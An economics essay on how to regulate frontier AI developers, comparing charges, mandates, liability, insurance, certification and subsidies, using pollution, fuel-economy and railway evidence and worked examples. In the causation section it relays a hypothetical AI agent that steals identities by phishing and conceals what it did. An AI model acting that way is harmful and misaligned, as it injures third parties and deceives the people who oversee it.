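A modest subsidy to frontier AI developers probably carries little risk of drawing in new companies. A few million dollars is unlikely to determine whether a company with more than $500 million in revenue trains another model. The risk would be greater if the government paid a large share of a developer's computing costs, or if smaller companies also qualified.

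### Evidence from sulphur dioxide trading

The US Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, limited total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants. The government gave each plant allowances to emit the gas, which it could trade or save for later. A tradable allowance works much like a charge, because a plant that emits another ton has to buy an allowance or give up the chance to sell one.

Economists forecast that the second phase, which began in 2000, would save between $784 million and $1.92 billion a year compared with a uniform standard, which sets the same requirement for every plant. *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) estimated the actual saving in 2002. It examined how 761 coal-fired generating units chose between types of coal and whether to install scrubbers, which remove the gas from exhaust. It then predicted what the same units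 would have done under a uniform standard that allowed the same total emissions.

Trading saved about $200 million in 1995 dollars, or roughly 20% of compliance costs. Chan and colleagues consider this a lower bound, partly because the limit on emissions was still fairly loose in 2002. But companies installed scrubbers at fourteen units that removed the gas at a cost of $247 to $1,702 per ton, when an allowance cost about $160. This added $88 million to costs in 2002. An earlier study found that compliance cost slightly more in the program's first two years than it would have under a uniform standard.

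A ton of sulphur dioxide does more damage to health in a densely populated area, but every allowance permitted one ton anywhere. Plants in the sparsely populated West could often cut emissions cheaply because they were close to mines with low-sulphur coal. They sold allowances to plants in the Midwest and East, where more people breathed the pollution.

Chan and colleagues estimated that health damage in 2002 was $2.1 billion higher than if every plant had kept to its own allowances, an increase of about 1.8% that corresponds to 386 additional deaths. Compared with the uniform standard, however, damage from the 761 units was $170 million lower under trading. Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting the $200 million cost saving from the $2.1 billion to conclude that trading did more harm than good, because the saving covers only those 761 units, while the $2.1 billion covers every plant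 in the program.

In *The social cost of trading*, Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn (2011) estimated that trading between 2000 and 2007 raised annual damage by $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion compared with the initial allowances, and by $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion compared with a uniform standard. The second range contradicts the finding of Chan and colleagues. One possible reason is that the uniform standard in Chan and colleagues' later study was loose enough to include emissions that the 761 units had covered by buying allowances from other plants, so the comparison would miss much of the damage from trading.

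Both studies found that trading raised damage compared with the initial allowances. The program put the same price on every ton, although some tons did much more harm than others, so it encouraged plants to move pollution to places where it did more damage. The government could have corrected this by requiring a plant near a city to hold more allowances per ton. The data needed to do this now exist, because researchers writing for the Cato Institute have calculated the damage from an additional ton of each of six pollutants for about 10,000 American sources.

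### Evidence from fuel-economy standards

American fuel-economy standards require each carmaker's new vehicles to travel a minimum average distance per gallon. The Congressional Budget Office's *Fuel Economy Standards Versus a Gasoline Tax* (2004) compared three ways to reduce petrol consumption by 10% in the long run. Raising the standards by 3.8 miles per gallon would cost $3.6 billion a year. If carmakers could trade credits, so that those with low costs improved fuel economy more, the same standards would cost $3.0 billion. A tax increase of 46 cents per gallon would cost $2.9 billion. All three figures include companies' lost profits. The figures for the standards also include higher vehicle prices, minus fuel savings, and the loss to people whom those prices deter from buying a new vehicle. The figure for the tax instead includes the expense and inconvenience of using less petrol, for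 example by sharing cars or taking the bus. It excludes the tax payments because they are transfers.

Letting carmakers divide the work according to their costs accounts for $0.6 billion of the $0.7 billion difference between the ordinary standards and the tax. Tradable credits would therefore achieve most of the long-run saving without a tax.

The tax has a larger advantage in the early years. A standard for new cars does not improve older ones, and it encourages people with new cars to drive more, because each mile costs them less. A fuel tax immediately gives every driver a reason to drive less. The office estimated that over the first 14 years, the tax would save 42% more petrol than standards with trading and cost 27% less.

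Academic estimates favour the tax more strongly. Jacobsen found that a standard costs three to six times as much as a comparable fuel tax. His model includes the used-car market, which earlier studies ignored and which accounts for nearly half of the standard's gross cost. It also allows for differences between carmakers. When the American companies sold fewer large, powerful vehicles to meet the standard, makers that already met it or paid fines sold more of them, which cancelled part of the fuel saving. Gardner Web's *Study*, a trade-press report on research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a range of six to fourteen times.

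These ratios come from simulations of policies that Congress did not adopt, and the simulations assume that drivers respond sensibly to the price of fuel. The Congressional Budget Office acknowledges that standards would look better if car buyers underestimated their fuel savings.

It also concluded that stricter standards would cost more than they were worth, because drivers already paid for the harm through petrol taxes. These averaged 41 cents per gallon, compared with a tentative estimate of 26 cents for the harm from oil dependence and emissions. An AI mandate could also cost more than it is worth. If A and B already expected to pay in full for the harm they caused, A would adopt the safety practice without a mandate, so a mandate would add only B's $14 million loss.

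### Applying the evidence to AI developers

No instrument measures the expected harm from an AI model in the way that monitors record a power plant's emissions or pumps measure the petrol a station sells. Baumol and Oates thought in 1971 that officials would rarely be able to calculate the damage from pollution either, so they suggested choosing an acceptable level of pollution and adjusting the charge until companies reached it. This works for a river because officials can test the water, but a few years without an AI catastrophe would not show whether a charge was high enough.

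Officials could charge for something easier to measure, but developers would respond to that measure. A charge on computing power might lead A to train fewer or smaller models, but it would give A no reason to make them safer. A charge on reported incidents would reward A for reporting fewer. For this reason, Cropper and Oates recommend charging for the harmful emissions themselves and treat a tax on a related input or product as a fallback.

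Officials can usually check whether a developer has adopted a particular practice, so a charge for skipping it could avoid the waste of making B spend $30 million, even if nobody could measure the remaining risk. But the charge would not discourage marginal releases or reward further improvement, because a price can do those things only if the risk is measured. Claims based on fuel or pollution that a price would be several times cheaper than a mandate are therefore too optimistic for AI.

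A price is especially useful when a regulator would otherwise have to study hundreds of companies, as with the 761 generating units. With only five or six frontier developers, officials could examine each one and grant exceptions, although the developers would have reason to exaggerate their costs. A market in safety credits would probably work badly with so few participants, since one large developer could influence the price or refuse to sell to a rival.

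Developers with little competition may already charge high prices and sell less than would be best for society. A charge on harm could then reduce sales further and do more damage than good. Cropper and Oates discuss the same problem for oil refineries and carmakers, and cite estimates that the loss from lower output is usually small compared with the gain from less pollution. We can't assume the same is true of AI without knowing how large the harm is.

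Sometimes one developer's precautions are of little use unless its rivals take them too. Suppose a thief can do the same damage with either A's or B's model weights. Protecting both sets prevents $24 million of expected harm a year, but protecting only one prevents none. Protection costs A $10 million and B $18 million, and each developer gains $4 million privately from protecting its own weights. If the legislature requires both to protect their weights, society gains $4 million. If each can pay $12 million instead, B will pay, because protection would cost it a net $14 million. A will protect its weights, but the thief can still steal B's, so society will lose $6 million.

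A charge of $24 million would solve the problem, but officials would have to know that each developer's protection depends on the other's. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends the economist Martin Weitzman's well-known comparison of prices and fixed limits. It reaches the related conclusion that tradable permits are never the most efficient instrument when the regulated goods are complements, meaning that each is more valuable alongside the other.

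### Menus of regulatory terms

A regulator that cannot see developers' costs or risks can offer them a choice of terms and learn from what they choose. For example, when developer B pays a $12 million charge to skip a practice, the regulator learns that adopting it would be expensive for B.

Economists have proposed a more elaborate menu for AI. A developer can open its records to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, or keep them private and pay for all the harm it causes, even if it was careful. A safe developer has little to fear from the auditor, while a dangerous one would rather accept the liability than let an auditor find its problems and make it fix them.

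The menu works only if each type of developer finds its intended track cheaper. Suppose a safe developer expects to cause $3 million of harm a year, and the audit track would cost it $1 million. A dangerous developer expects to cause $12 million, and the audit track would cost it $20 million because of the repairs. The safe developer chooses the audit and the dangerous one chooses liability. But if auditors missed half the problems, the audit track might cost the dangerous developer only $10 million. It would then choose the audit too, and get the lighter rules meant for safe developers.

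Liability also has to be credible. If the dangerous developer could pay only a fifth of the damages, its expected bill would fall to $2.4 million. It would still choose liability but would have little reason to become safer.

The menu also relies on developers knowing how dangerous their models are. A developer that wrongly believed its models were safe might choose the audit, and a good auditor could correct the mistake. But if it chose liability to keep its records private, nobody outside the company would examine its models before an accident.

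## When does liability do better than a mandate?

Under liability, the developer estimates an AI model's risk when it decides how much care to take, and it usually knows its own models better than a regulator does. Officials don't have to estimate the risk in advance, as they would to set a charge on expected harm. But the developer pays only if someone sues it successfully, and it can't pay more than it owns.

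*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), by the Harvard legal economist Shavell, presents a simple mathematical model of this trade-off. Shavell compares liability with a uniform standard, then works out what happens when a government uses both.

### Shavell's model

Each firm spends an amount x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h, which differs between firms, and each firm knows its own h. To keep the total cost to society as low as possible, a firm should choose x to minimise

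x + p(x) × h.

At the best level of care in Shavell's model, one more dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm. Firms that could do more harm should therefore spend more on care.

Under liability, victims sue with probability q, and the firm can pay at most its assets, y. A firm that considers only its own costs will minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The firm acts as if an accident would cause harm of only q × min(h, y). If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, this equals h and the firm takes exactly the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little. But as long as h is below y, firms that could do more harm still take more care.

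A regulator that can't see each firm's h has to set one standard, s, for all of them. If it knows the average harm, E(h), it will minimise

s + p(s) × E(h).

This is the same problem that a single firm with average harm would face, so the best uniform standard is s\* = x\*(E(h)). Firms less dangerous than average have to spend too much on care, and more dangerous firms can spend too little.

Liability does better than a mandate if firms differ widely and expect to pay for most of the harm they cause. A mandate does better if firms are very similar, are unlikely to be sued, or have few assets.

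When a government uses both a standard and liability, each firm takes the level of care the standard requires or the level its liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. Suppose the regulator slightly lowers the standard from s\*, the best level without liability. Without liability, every firm would cut its care, but with liability, the most dangerous firms keep spending more than the standard requires because they fear suits. Only the less dangerous firms cut back, and many of them were spending too much. The best standard alongside liability, s\*\*, is therefore usually lower than s\*. It is the right level of care for the average firm among those that would spend less than s\*\* under liability alone.

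There are two exceptions. If liability is so weak that no firm would exceed the standard, adding it changes nothing and the regulator should keep the standard at s\*. If victims always sue and firms can always pay, liability alone gives the ideal result.

### A numerical example

In Shavell's example, a firm that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability e^(−0.1x). The harm a firm would cause is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. The least dangerous firm should spend $69.08 on care and the most dangerous $92.10. The best uniform standard is $86.12, which is the right amount for a firm that would cause the average harm of $55,000.

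Shavell reports the best standards for three combinations of assets and chance of suit. The average costs in the table follow from his formula and are the cost of care plus the expected harm. If every firm took the ideal amount of care, the average would be $94.62.

| Assets and chance of suit | Average cost, liability alone | Average cost, $86.12 standard alone | Best standard alongside liability | Average cost, both |
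|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.12 | $70 | $94.73 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.12 | $76 | $96.04 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.12 | $86.12 | $96.12 |

Liability is clearly better in the first case, and the standard is clearly better in the third. Shavell also ranks liability first in the second case, but the standard comes out about five cents ahead under his formula, so the two are best treated as tied.

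The $70 standard affects only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, and the $76 standard only those that would cause less than about $31,000, because the others already spend more to avoid damages. In the third case, every firm spends exactly what the standard requires. Using both instruments saves little in this example, at most 13 cents per firm compared with liability alone in the first two cases. The saving depends on an invented accident formula, so the example shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

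The model leaves out administrative costs, which tend to favour liability because courts get involved only after someone is hurt. Shavell supposes that the legal system spends $200 on each accident and that the chance of an accident is about 0.0003, so the expected cost is six cents per firm. Checking whether a firm complies with a standard would usually cost more than that. A regulator could narrow the gap by inspecting only a random sample of firms.

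### Who knows more about the risk

Sometimes a regulator knows about a danger that firms underestimate. Shavell extends his example by adding $0, $10,000 or $20,000 to the harm that every firm would cause, and only the regulator knows which. Firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit. If the added harm is $0, the best standard to use alongside liability is zero, because firms are already more careful than they need to be. The best standard is $70 if the added harm is $10,000, and $81 if it is $20,000.

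*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a companion paper by Shavell (1983), argues that societies broadly follow this logic. They leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. A person cutting down a tree knows more than any official about the danger to the neighbour's garage, and can usually pay for the damage. A nuclear accident, however, could cost more than the operator owns, and a victim of a carcinogen may never find out which company was responsible.

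Frontier AI developers hold most of the technical knowledge, which favours liability. But the damage from a catastrophe could exceed their assets and be hard to trace to any one of them, which favours a mandate. A government might also know more than developers about some shared risks, such as how much a model's advice would help someone build a biological weapon.

Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that liability is especially suitable when experts disagree as much as they do about AI. Legislators have to agree on how dangerous a technology is before they can choose a sensible mandate, whereas damages rise with the harm that occurs. This is an advantage, but how much care a developer takes still depends on its own estimate of the risk. A developer that thinks an accident is a tenth as likely as it really is will expect to pay a tenth as much in damages, and will take too little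 care even if the courts work perfectly.

### Developers A and B under liability

The safety practice from the earlier examples costs developer A $10 million a year and developer B $30 million. For each developer, it brings $4 million in private benefits and prevents $12 million of expected harm to others. A's net cost is $6 million, so A will adopt the practice only if it expects to pay for at least half of the harm. B's net cost is $26 million, more than twice the harm. Ordinary damages only compensate victims, so they will never be high enough to make adoption worthwhile for B.

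To see how q and y affect A's decision, suppose the practice lowers the yearly chance of a $12 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. If A owns $9 billion and there is an 80% chance that victims would sue successfully, A expects to pay $7.2 billion in damages if an accident happens, or 60% of the harm, so it adopts the practice. If A owns only $6 billion, it expects to pay $4.8 billion, or 40% of the harm, so it does not adopt the practice.

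Now suppose the industry consists of four developers like A and one like B.

| Policy | Who adopts the practice | Cost of the practice | Private and external benefits | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | All five | $70M | $80M | +$10M |
| Liability, developers expect to pay 60% of the harm | The four like A | $40M | $64M | +$24M |
| Liability, developers expect to pay 40% of the harm | Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |

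The first liability rule does better than the mandate because it lets B skip the practice. Under the second, companies spend nothing on the practice, so the rule prevents none of the $60 million of expected harm and is worth $10 million a year less than the mandate. A study that compared only compliance costs would still rank the second rule as the cheapest policy.

Doing nothing can still be better than a bad mandate, such as the earlier one that covered only A and B and lost $8 million a year. A legislature could also follow Shavell's advice by requiring a basic precaution that is worthwhile even for B and relying on liability to get the others to do more.

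### Firms that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies how firms behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. An injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment as if it were for $30,000. It therefore takes too little care, and it may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. For example, a utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it stands to lose only $100 million.

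*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found evidence of both effects in the Texas oil and gas industry, where small producers could escape the cost of pollution by going bankrupt. It used state records to study a rule that required producers to have insurance or a bond, which guarantees that money will be available if the producer fails to meet its obligations. The rule substantially improved small firms' environmental performance and reduced their production. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, but some of the most expensive production stopped.

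This is good evidence that firms act differently when they are made able to pay for the harm they cause, but it is less clear how well the evidence applies to AI developers. Wells pollute often enough for a producer to expect a bill, whereas an AI developer may go years without a serious accident and conclude that it will never have one.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that negligence works better for firms with limited assets, because a firm that takes reasonable care pays no damages.

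Suppose the yearly chance of the $12 billion accident is 0.15% without the practice and 0.05% with it, and A expects to pay for 40% of the harm. Under strict liability, adopting the practice would lower A's expected damages from $7.2 million to $2.4 million a year. The saving of $4.8 million is less than A's net cost of $6 million, so A would not adopt it. Under negligence, if courts regard the practice as reasonable care, A would save the whole $7.2 million and adopt it.

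The drawback is that A then pays nothing for the remaining $6 million of expected harm. Like a company that has complied with a mandate, it has little reason to look for further improvements or drop a product that is not worth its risk.

Courts may also define reasonable care narrowly. Weil points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been safer. He expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a capable model. He favours strict liability because the developer would then have to weigh that question itself.

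Negligence is the default liability rule in the United States. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that it already applies to AI developers through tort law, the body of law that lets injured people sue, without any new statute. Courts impose strict liability on a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Frontier AI could conceivably qualify, since few companies develop it and its risks may be unusually large. But judges rarely add activities to the list, and they usually don't apply this rule to an object after its maker has sold it.

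Product liability is a more likely route to something close to strict liability. As of 2024, most courts that had considered the question didn't treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one (van der Merwe et al., 2024). But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot to proceed, insofar as they concerned the app's design.

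The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. An injured person has to show that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It doesn't let companies claim for their own losses, so it would not cover much of the damage from a cyberattack on businesses.

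### Causation and misuse

A victim also has to prove that the developer caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model. Even if she does, the developer may blame a company that modified the model or the business that ran it.

The new European directive makes liability easier to prove. When a product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. Courts can also order a developer to disclose evidence.

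American courts tend to excuse a defendant if a third party's misuse of its product was unforeseeable. AI developers will find it hard to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, because many have publicly warned about it. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that some courts have protected gun makers even from suits over foreseeable misuse. They expect states to differ in how they treat such cases.

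Sometimes an AI system causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. Weil imagines a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities through phishing emails and hides what it has done. Under existing law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken, which may be impossible. Weil helped design Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, a proposal to close this gap. It would let victims recover from the developer if the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct.

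Each of these obstacles lowers q, and their effects multiply. Suppose victims have an 80% chance of tracing an accident to A, a 70% chance of proving causation and an 80% chance of persuading the court that the accident was foreseeable. Even if A can pay in full, it expects to pay for only about 45% of the harm, which is too little to make it adopt the practice.

A mandate can raise those odds for a victim who can show that A skipped a required practice, because courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. This is another reason to use both instruments. A company that has obeyed every regulation can still be negligent, unless the legislature has decided otherwise. In Illinois and New York, courts may have to decide how much weight a violation of the state's AI act carries in an ordinary negligence case.

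Lawsuits can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most claims settle without setting a precedent. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that if a government had to choose only one instrument for frontier AI, it should probably choose regulation. They would still keep liability as a supplement, partly because an industry would find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency.

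### Harm larger than a developer's assets

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether AI developers could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion, which he takes as roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and thought Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors.

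Those figures are out of date. Trout put Anthropic's yearly revenue at about $2 billion. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) put it at more than thirty times that. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, and by September 2026 it was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed. Revenue and valuation don't measure the money available to victims, and a catastrophe could destroy a company's value overnight. Still, the leading developers are now much more likely to be able to pay for a $20 billion accident.

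The state laws count an incident as catastrophic starting at $1 billion in property damage, so the leading developers could probably pay for a wide range of serious accidents. When the damage exceeds what even they could pay, liability gives every developer a weaker incentive to prevent it. A pandemic that began with help from an AI model could cost trillions of dollars, and no developer would pay more than a fraction of that. Judges also sometimes limit damages because they consider an enormous liability unfair.

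Trout doubts that a shortage of assets is the main reason developers take too little care. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. In his view, the race for market share and founders' overconfidence matter more. If he is right, making sure developers can pay damages won't be enough, because they will still underestimate the chance of having to pay them.

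*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes using punitive damages to deal with harm that no company could pay for. Courts normally award these damages on top of compensation to punish outrageous conduct. Weil suggests awarding them when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, even if the developer was not malicious. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money.

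Suppose A can expect to pay for only 40% of the $12 million in expected harm that the practice would prevent each year. That leaves $7.2 million a year that A can ignore. If the same weakness in A's models also creates a 10% yearly chance of a small accident, a court could add $72 million in punitive damages for each one. This would raise A's expected yearly bill by $7.2 million, to the full $12 million, and A would adopt the practice if it also prevented the small accidents.

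The court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, which ordinary liability doesn't require. If it overestimated the risk, it could make even B adopt the practice at a loss to society. American courts also restrict how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, so a court might not be able to award $72 million after a very small accident. The proposal also does nothing about catastrophes that come without a warning.

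### Compulsory insurance

A government can instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Shavell (1986) uses a model to explain why many would not do so voluntarily. If the injurer with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. An injurer that isn't averse to risk would therefore buy no cover.

The effect of insurance on safety depends largely on whether the insurer can see how careful its customer is. Suppose A owns $4 billion and victims of a $12 billion accident would certainly sue. The practice lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points, which saves A $4 million a year in expected damages, but it has a net cost of $6 million. If the law made A buy $2 billion of cover, the practice would also save the insurer $2 million a year. An insurer that could verify the practice might pass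 this saving on as a lower premium, and A's total saving of $6 million would then just cover the net cost. An insurer that couldn't verify it would charge the same premium either way, so A would still not adopt the practice. A would also have less reason to prevent smaller accidents, because the insurer would pay for them.

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, tries to identify when insurers reduce harm overall. Insurers have done best when they specialised in one industry or were mutuals, which their policyholders own. American Nuclear Insurers, a specialist that covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases premiums partly on what it finds. A dominant insurer also has more reason to invest in safety research, since rivals can't lure away its customers after it has made them safer. The American fund for oil spills, by contrast,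 is financed mainly by a fixed tax per barrel, which an oil company pays at the same rate however careful it is.

For frontier AI, Trout warns against requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover. Insurers would probably exclude catastrophes if they could, and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would change very little. He recommends requiring only the few leading developers to buy around $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes. These developers could not insure themselves through subsidiaries, and insurers could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure.

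Probably no one would sell such a policy voluntarily. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the amount covered, but that the market would fail much above $500 million. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, which is more than A spends on the practice, although part of the premium would eventually go to victims. Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they fail, making insurers share the risk through a joint association.

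Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two critics whom Trout discusses, draw on the experience of cyber insurance to argue that insurers might not be able to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Trout replies that insurers can at least charge more for larger operations, which discourages excessive activity, and can refuse cover to companies that skip basic precautions. Insurers have managed fairly well with dangers they recognised but could not measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents. They failed badly with dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a novel AI accident could easily be one of these.

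Under a negligence rule, courts judge companies largely by what the rest of the industry does. A single insurer for the whole industry might therefore prefer modest safety standards, because raising them would make more of its customers negligent. For this reason, Trout recommends strict liability, which would give the insurer a direct interest in reducing accidents. But strict liability would also remove the sharp incentive that negligence gives to firms with few assets.

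### Protection from suits in exchange for certification

Some proposals would reward careful developers by reducing their liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to supervision by government-authorised private bodies, which would certify those that meet a heightened standard of care. Victims could not sue a certified developer in tort when a user misused its model. Several bodies would compete, so that governments could learn which approach worked best.

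A California bill, SB 813, originally offered much broader protection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2025 version, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have been a defence against any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there.

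This kind of protection works much like a negligence rule, except that a private certifier decides what counts as enough care. Suppose again that A's expected damages are $7.2 million a year without the practice. If the certifier requires the practice, A will adopt it, at a net cost of $6 million, to avoid those damages. A would not adopt it under strict liability.

But if the certifier accepted less, A would avoid $7.2 million in damages for little more than the cost of the paperwork. A richer developer that would have adopted the practice to avoid damages would lose its reason to do so. Competition between certifiers could make this worse, because developers would prefer the most lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this. The committee was sceptical of the bill's safeguards, since certifiers would have audited their own independence and the Attorney General could not have changed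 their plans. The committee also objected that immunity discourages care and makes injured people bear losses for which they are not responsible.

The legislature removed the immunity from SB 813 before the bill became law on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in the legislation tracker GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, but doesn't require any developer to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the act's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The act creates no liability merely for failing to meet a standard. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January.

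Passing an audit could still help a developer in court. Suppose A can pass only by adopting the practice, which leaves $6 million of expected harm a year. A would adopt it if passing reduced the share of the harm it expected to pay for from 40% to 20% or less. Its expected damages would then fall from $7.2 million to at most $1.2 million, enough to cover its $6 million net cost. Whether passing lowers a developer's share that much will depend on judges and juries, and the agency may not designate the first organisations until 2028.

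## What happened when governments required a practice and helped pay for it?

The US government has often required companies to adopt a practice, or penalised them for not adopting it, while paying part of the cost. It has done so for pollution equipment, automatic braking on trains, electronic health records and carbon capture at power plants. Each practice was worth its cost if its benefit to others exceeded the subsidy companies would have needed to adopt it voluntarily, plus the economic loss from raising that money. The four cases are better evidence of whether a practice was worth its cost than of which policy was cheapest, because Congress didn't put some companies under a mandate and comparable ones under a charge or liability alone.

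### Tax relief for pollution equipment

In 1969 Congress let companies deduct the cost of certified pollution-control equipment from their taxable income over five years, instead of over its much longer working life. Separate federal standards for air and water required companies to reduce pollution, the approach that Congress "overwhelmingly preferred", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Tax incentives and the environment* (1971). A 1969 bill summarised by the Senate Finance Committee paired the faster deduction with the repeal of a general investment tax credit that would have helped pay for the same equipment.

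The write-off covered only plants already operating before 1969, which were built before most of the standards existed. This limit also kept the subsidy from attracting new polluters. The relief expired at the end of 1975, but Congress then made it permanent and added a partial investment credit (Environmental Law Reporter, 1976).

A faster write-off postpones tax without cancelling it. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Five-Year Amortization of Pollution Control Facilities*, which describes a state version of the relief, likens it to an interest-free loan. Suppose a company bought $10 million of equipment that would last 15 years, with an interest rate of 8% and a tax rate of 48%, the main American corporate rate for most of the 1970s. Deducting the cost evenly over five years instead of 15 would save the company about $1.1 million in present value, reducing the equipment's after-tax cost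 from about $7.3 million to $6.2 million.

No company would spend $6.2 million on equipment that earned it nothing just to save $1.1 million, so the standards must have caused most of the adoption. The relief could have changed a company's decision only for equipment that nearly paid for itself, for example by recovering chemicals the company could sell. In a report for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Michaels, Akeson and colleagues (1997) examined how six highly polluting industries would respond if the write-off were made more generous or less generous. They gave the direction of the response but not its size.

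A subsidy this small rarely changes whether a practice is worth requiring. At a tax loss of 30 cents per dollar, the relief in the example adds about $0.3 million to the cost of a $10 million investment, so a standard that prevented $13 million of harm would pass the test with or without the relief.

### Automatic braking on railways

In September 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal in the Chatsworth neighbourhood of Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress responded the next month by requiring railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015. The system tracks trains by radio and stops any that are about to pass a red signal, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone or run through a switch left in the wrong position. The mandate applied to main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic gases, about 60,000 of the country's 160,000 miles of track.

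The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, estimated that positive train control would cost $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring $674 million in safety benefits. In *Positive Train Control* (2013), GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the quality of the data, some of which was ten years old. But it agreed that the costs probably exceeded the benefits.

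The gap is so large partly because the system does nothing about trespassers or collisions at road crossings, which account for 95% of rail deaths. Other train accidents killed about ten people a year between 2003 and 2012. Even if the system had prevented all such deaths for 20 years, it would have cost about $66 million per life saved. The regulator's estimate of the benefits also included injuries, property damage and delays. An average based on past accidents could understate the risk of a rare disaster, such as a chlorine leak in a large city, but the true benefits would have to be about 20 times the estimate to cover the cost.

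Savings for the railroads themselves could also have closed the gap. Resor, Smith and Patel had estimated that the system would cost the largest freight railroads $2.3 billion to $4.4 billion and bring annual benefits of $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion. At that rate, the benefits would have covered even the regulator's much higher cost estimate in about six years. The railroads' trade association disputed this and, according to Progressive Railroading (2010), filed a consultants' analysis that found no substantial business benefits.

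The association had an interest in that conclusion because it was fighting parts of the rule, but the railroads' earlier behaviour supports the conclusion. One railroad had run a successful trial on 250 miles of track between 1987 and 1993, then abandoned the system because it was expensive and technically immature. In *Positive Train Control*, a critique of the regulator's analysis, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University asks why a mandate was necessary if railroads expected to profit. GAO thought some savings were possible with further investment. One railroad, for example, expected to save another 1% to 2% of its fuel.

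Freight railroads paid for most of the work themselves, at a cost their association put at about $8 billion. Commuter railroads expected to pay at least $2 billion. Many of these are public agencies that depend on government money even for running costs, so they would have needed help whether or not the system was worth its cost. Congress later gave them grants, including about $197 million in 2017. The mandate cost about 20 times its estimated safety benefits, but because freight railroads' spending was largely unsubsidized, using subsidies to identify wasteful mandates would have missed most of this one.

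Installation was slow because many components did not exist when Congress set the deadline. By the end of 2012, railroads had spent $2.8 billion and installed about a third of the trackside units, but had fully equipped fewer than 1% of the locomotives that needed work. Congress extended the deadline, and the railroads finished at the end of 2020. They had chosen not to install the system widely before 2008, so the mandate was almost certainly the main reason they did.

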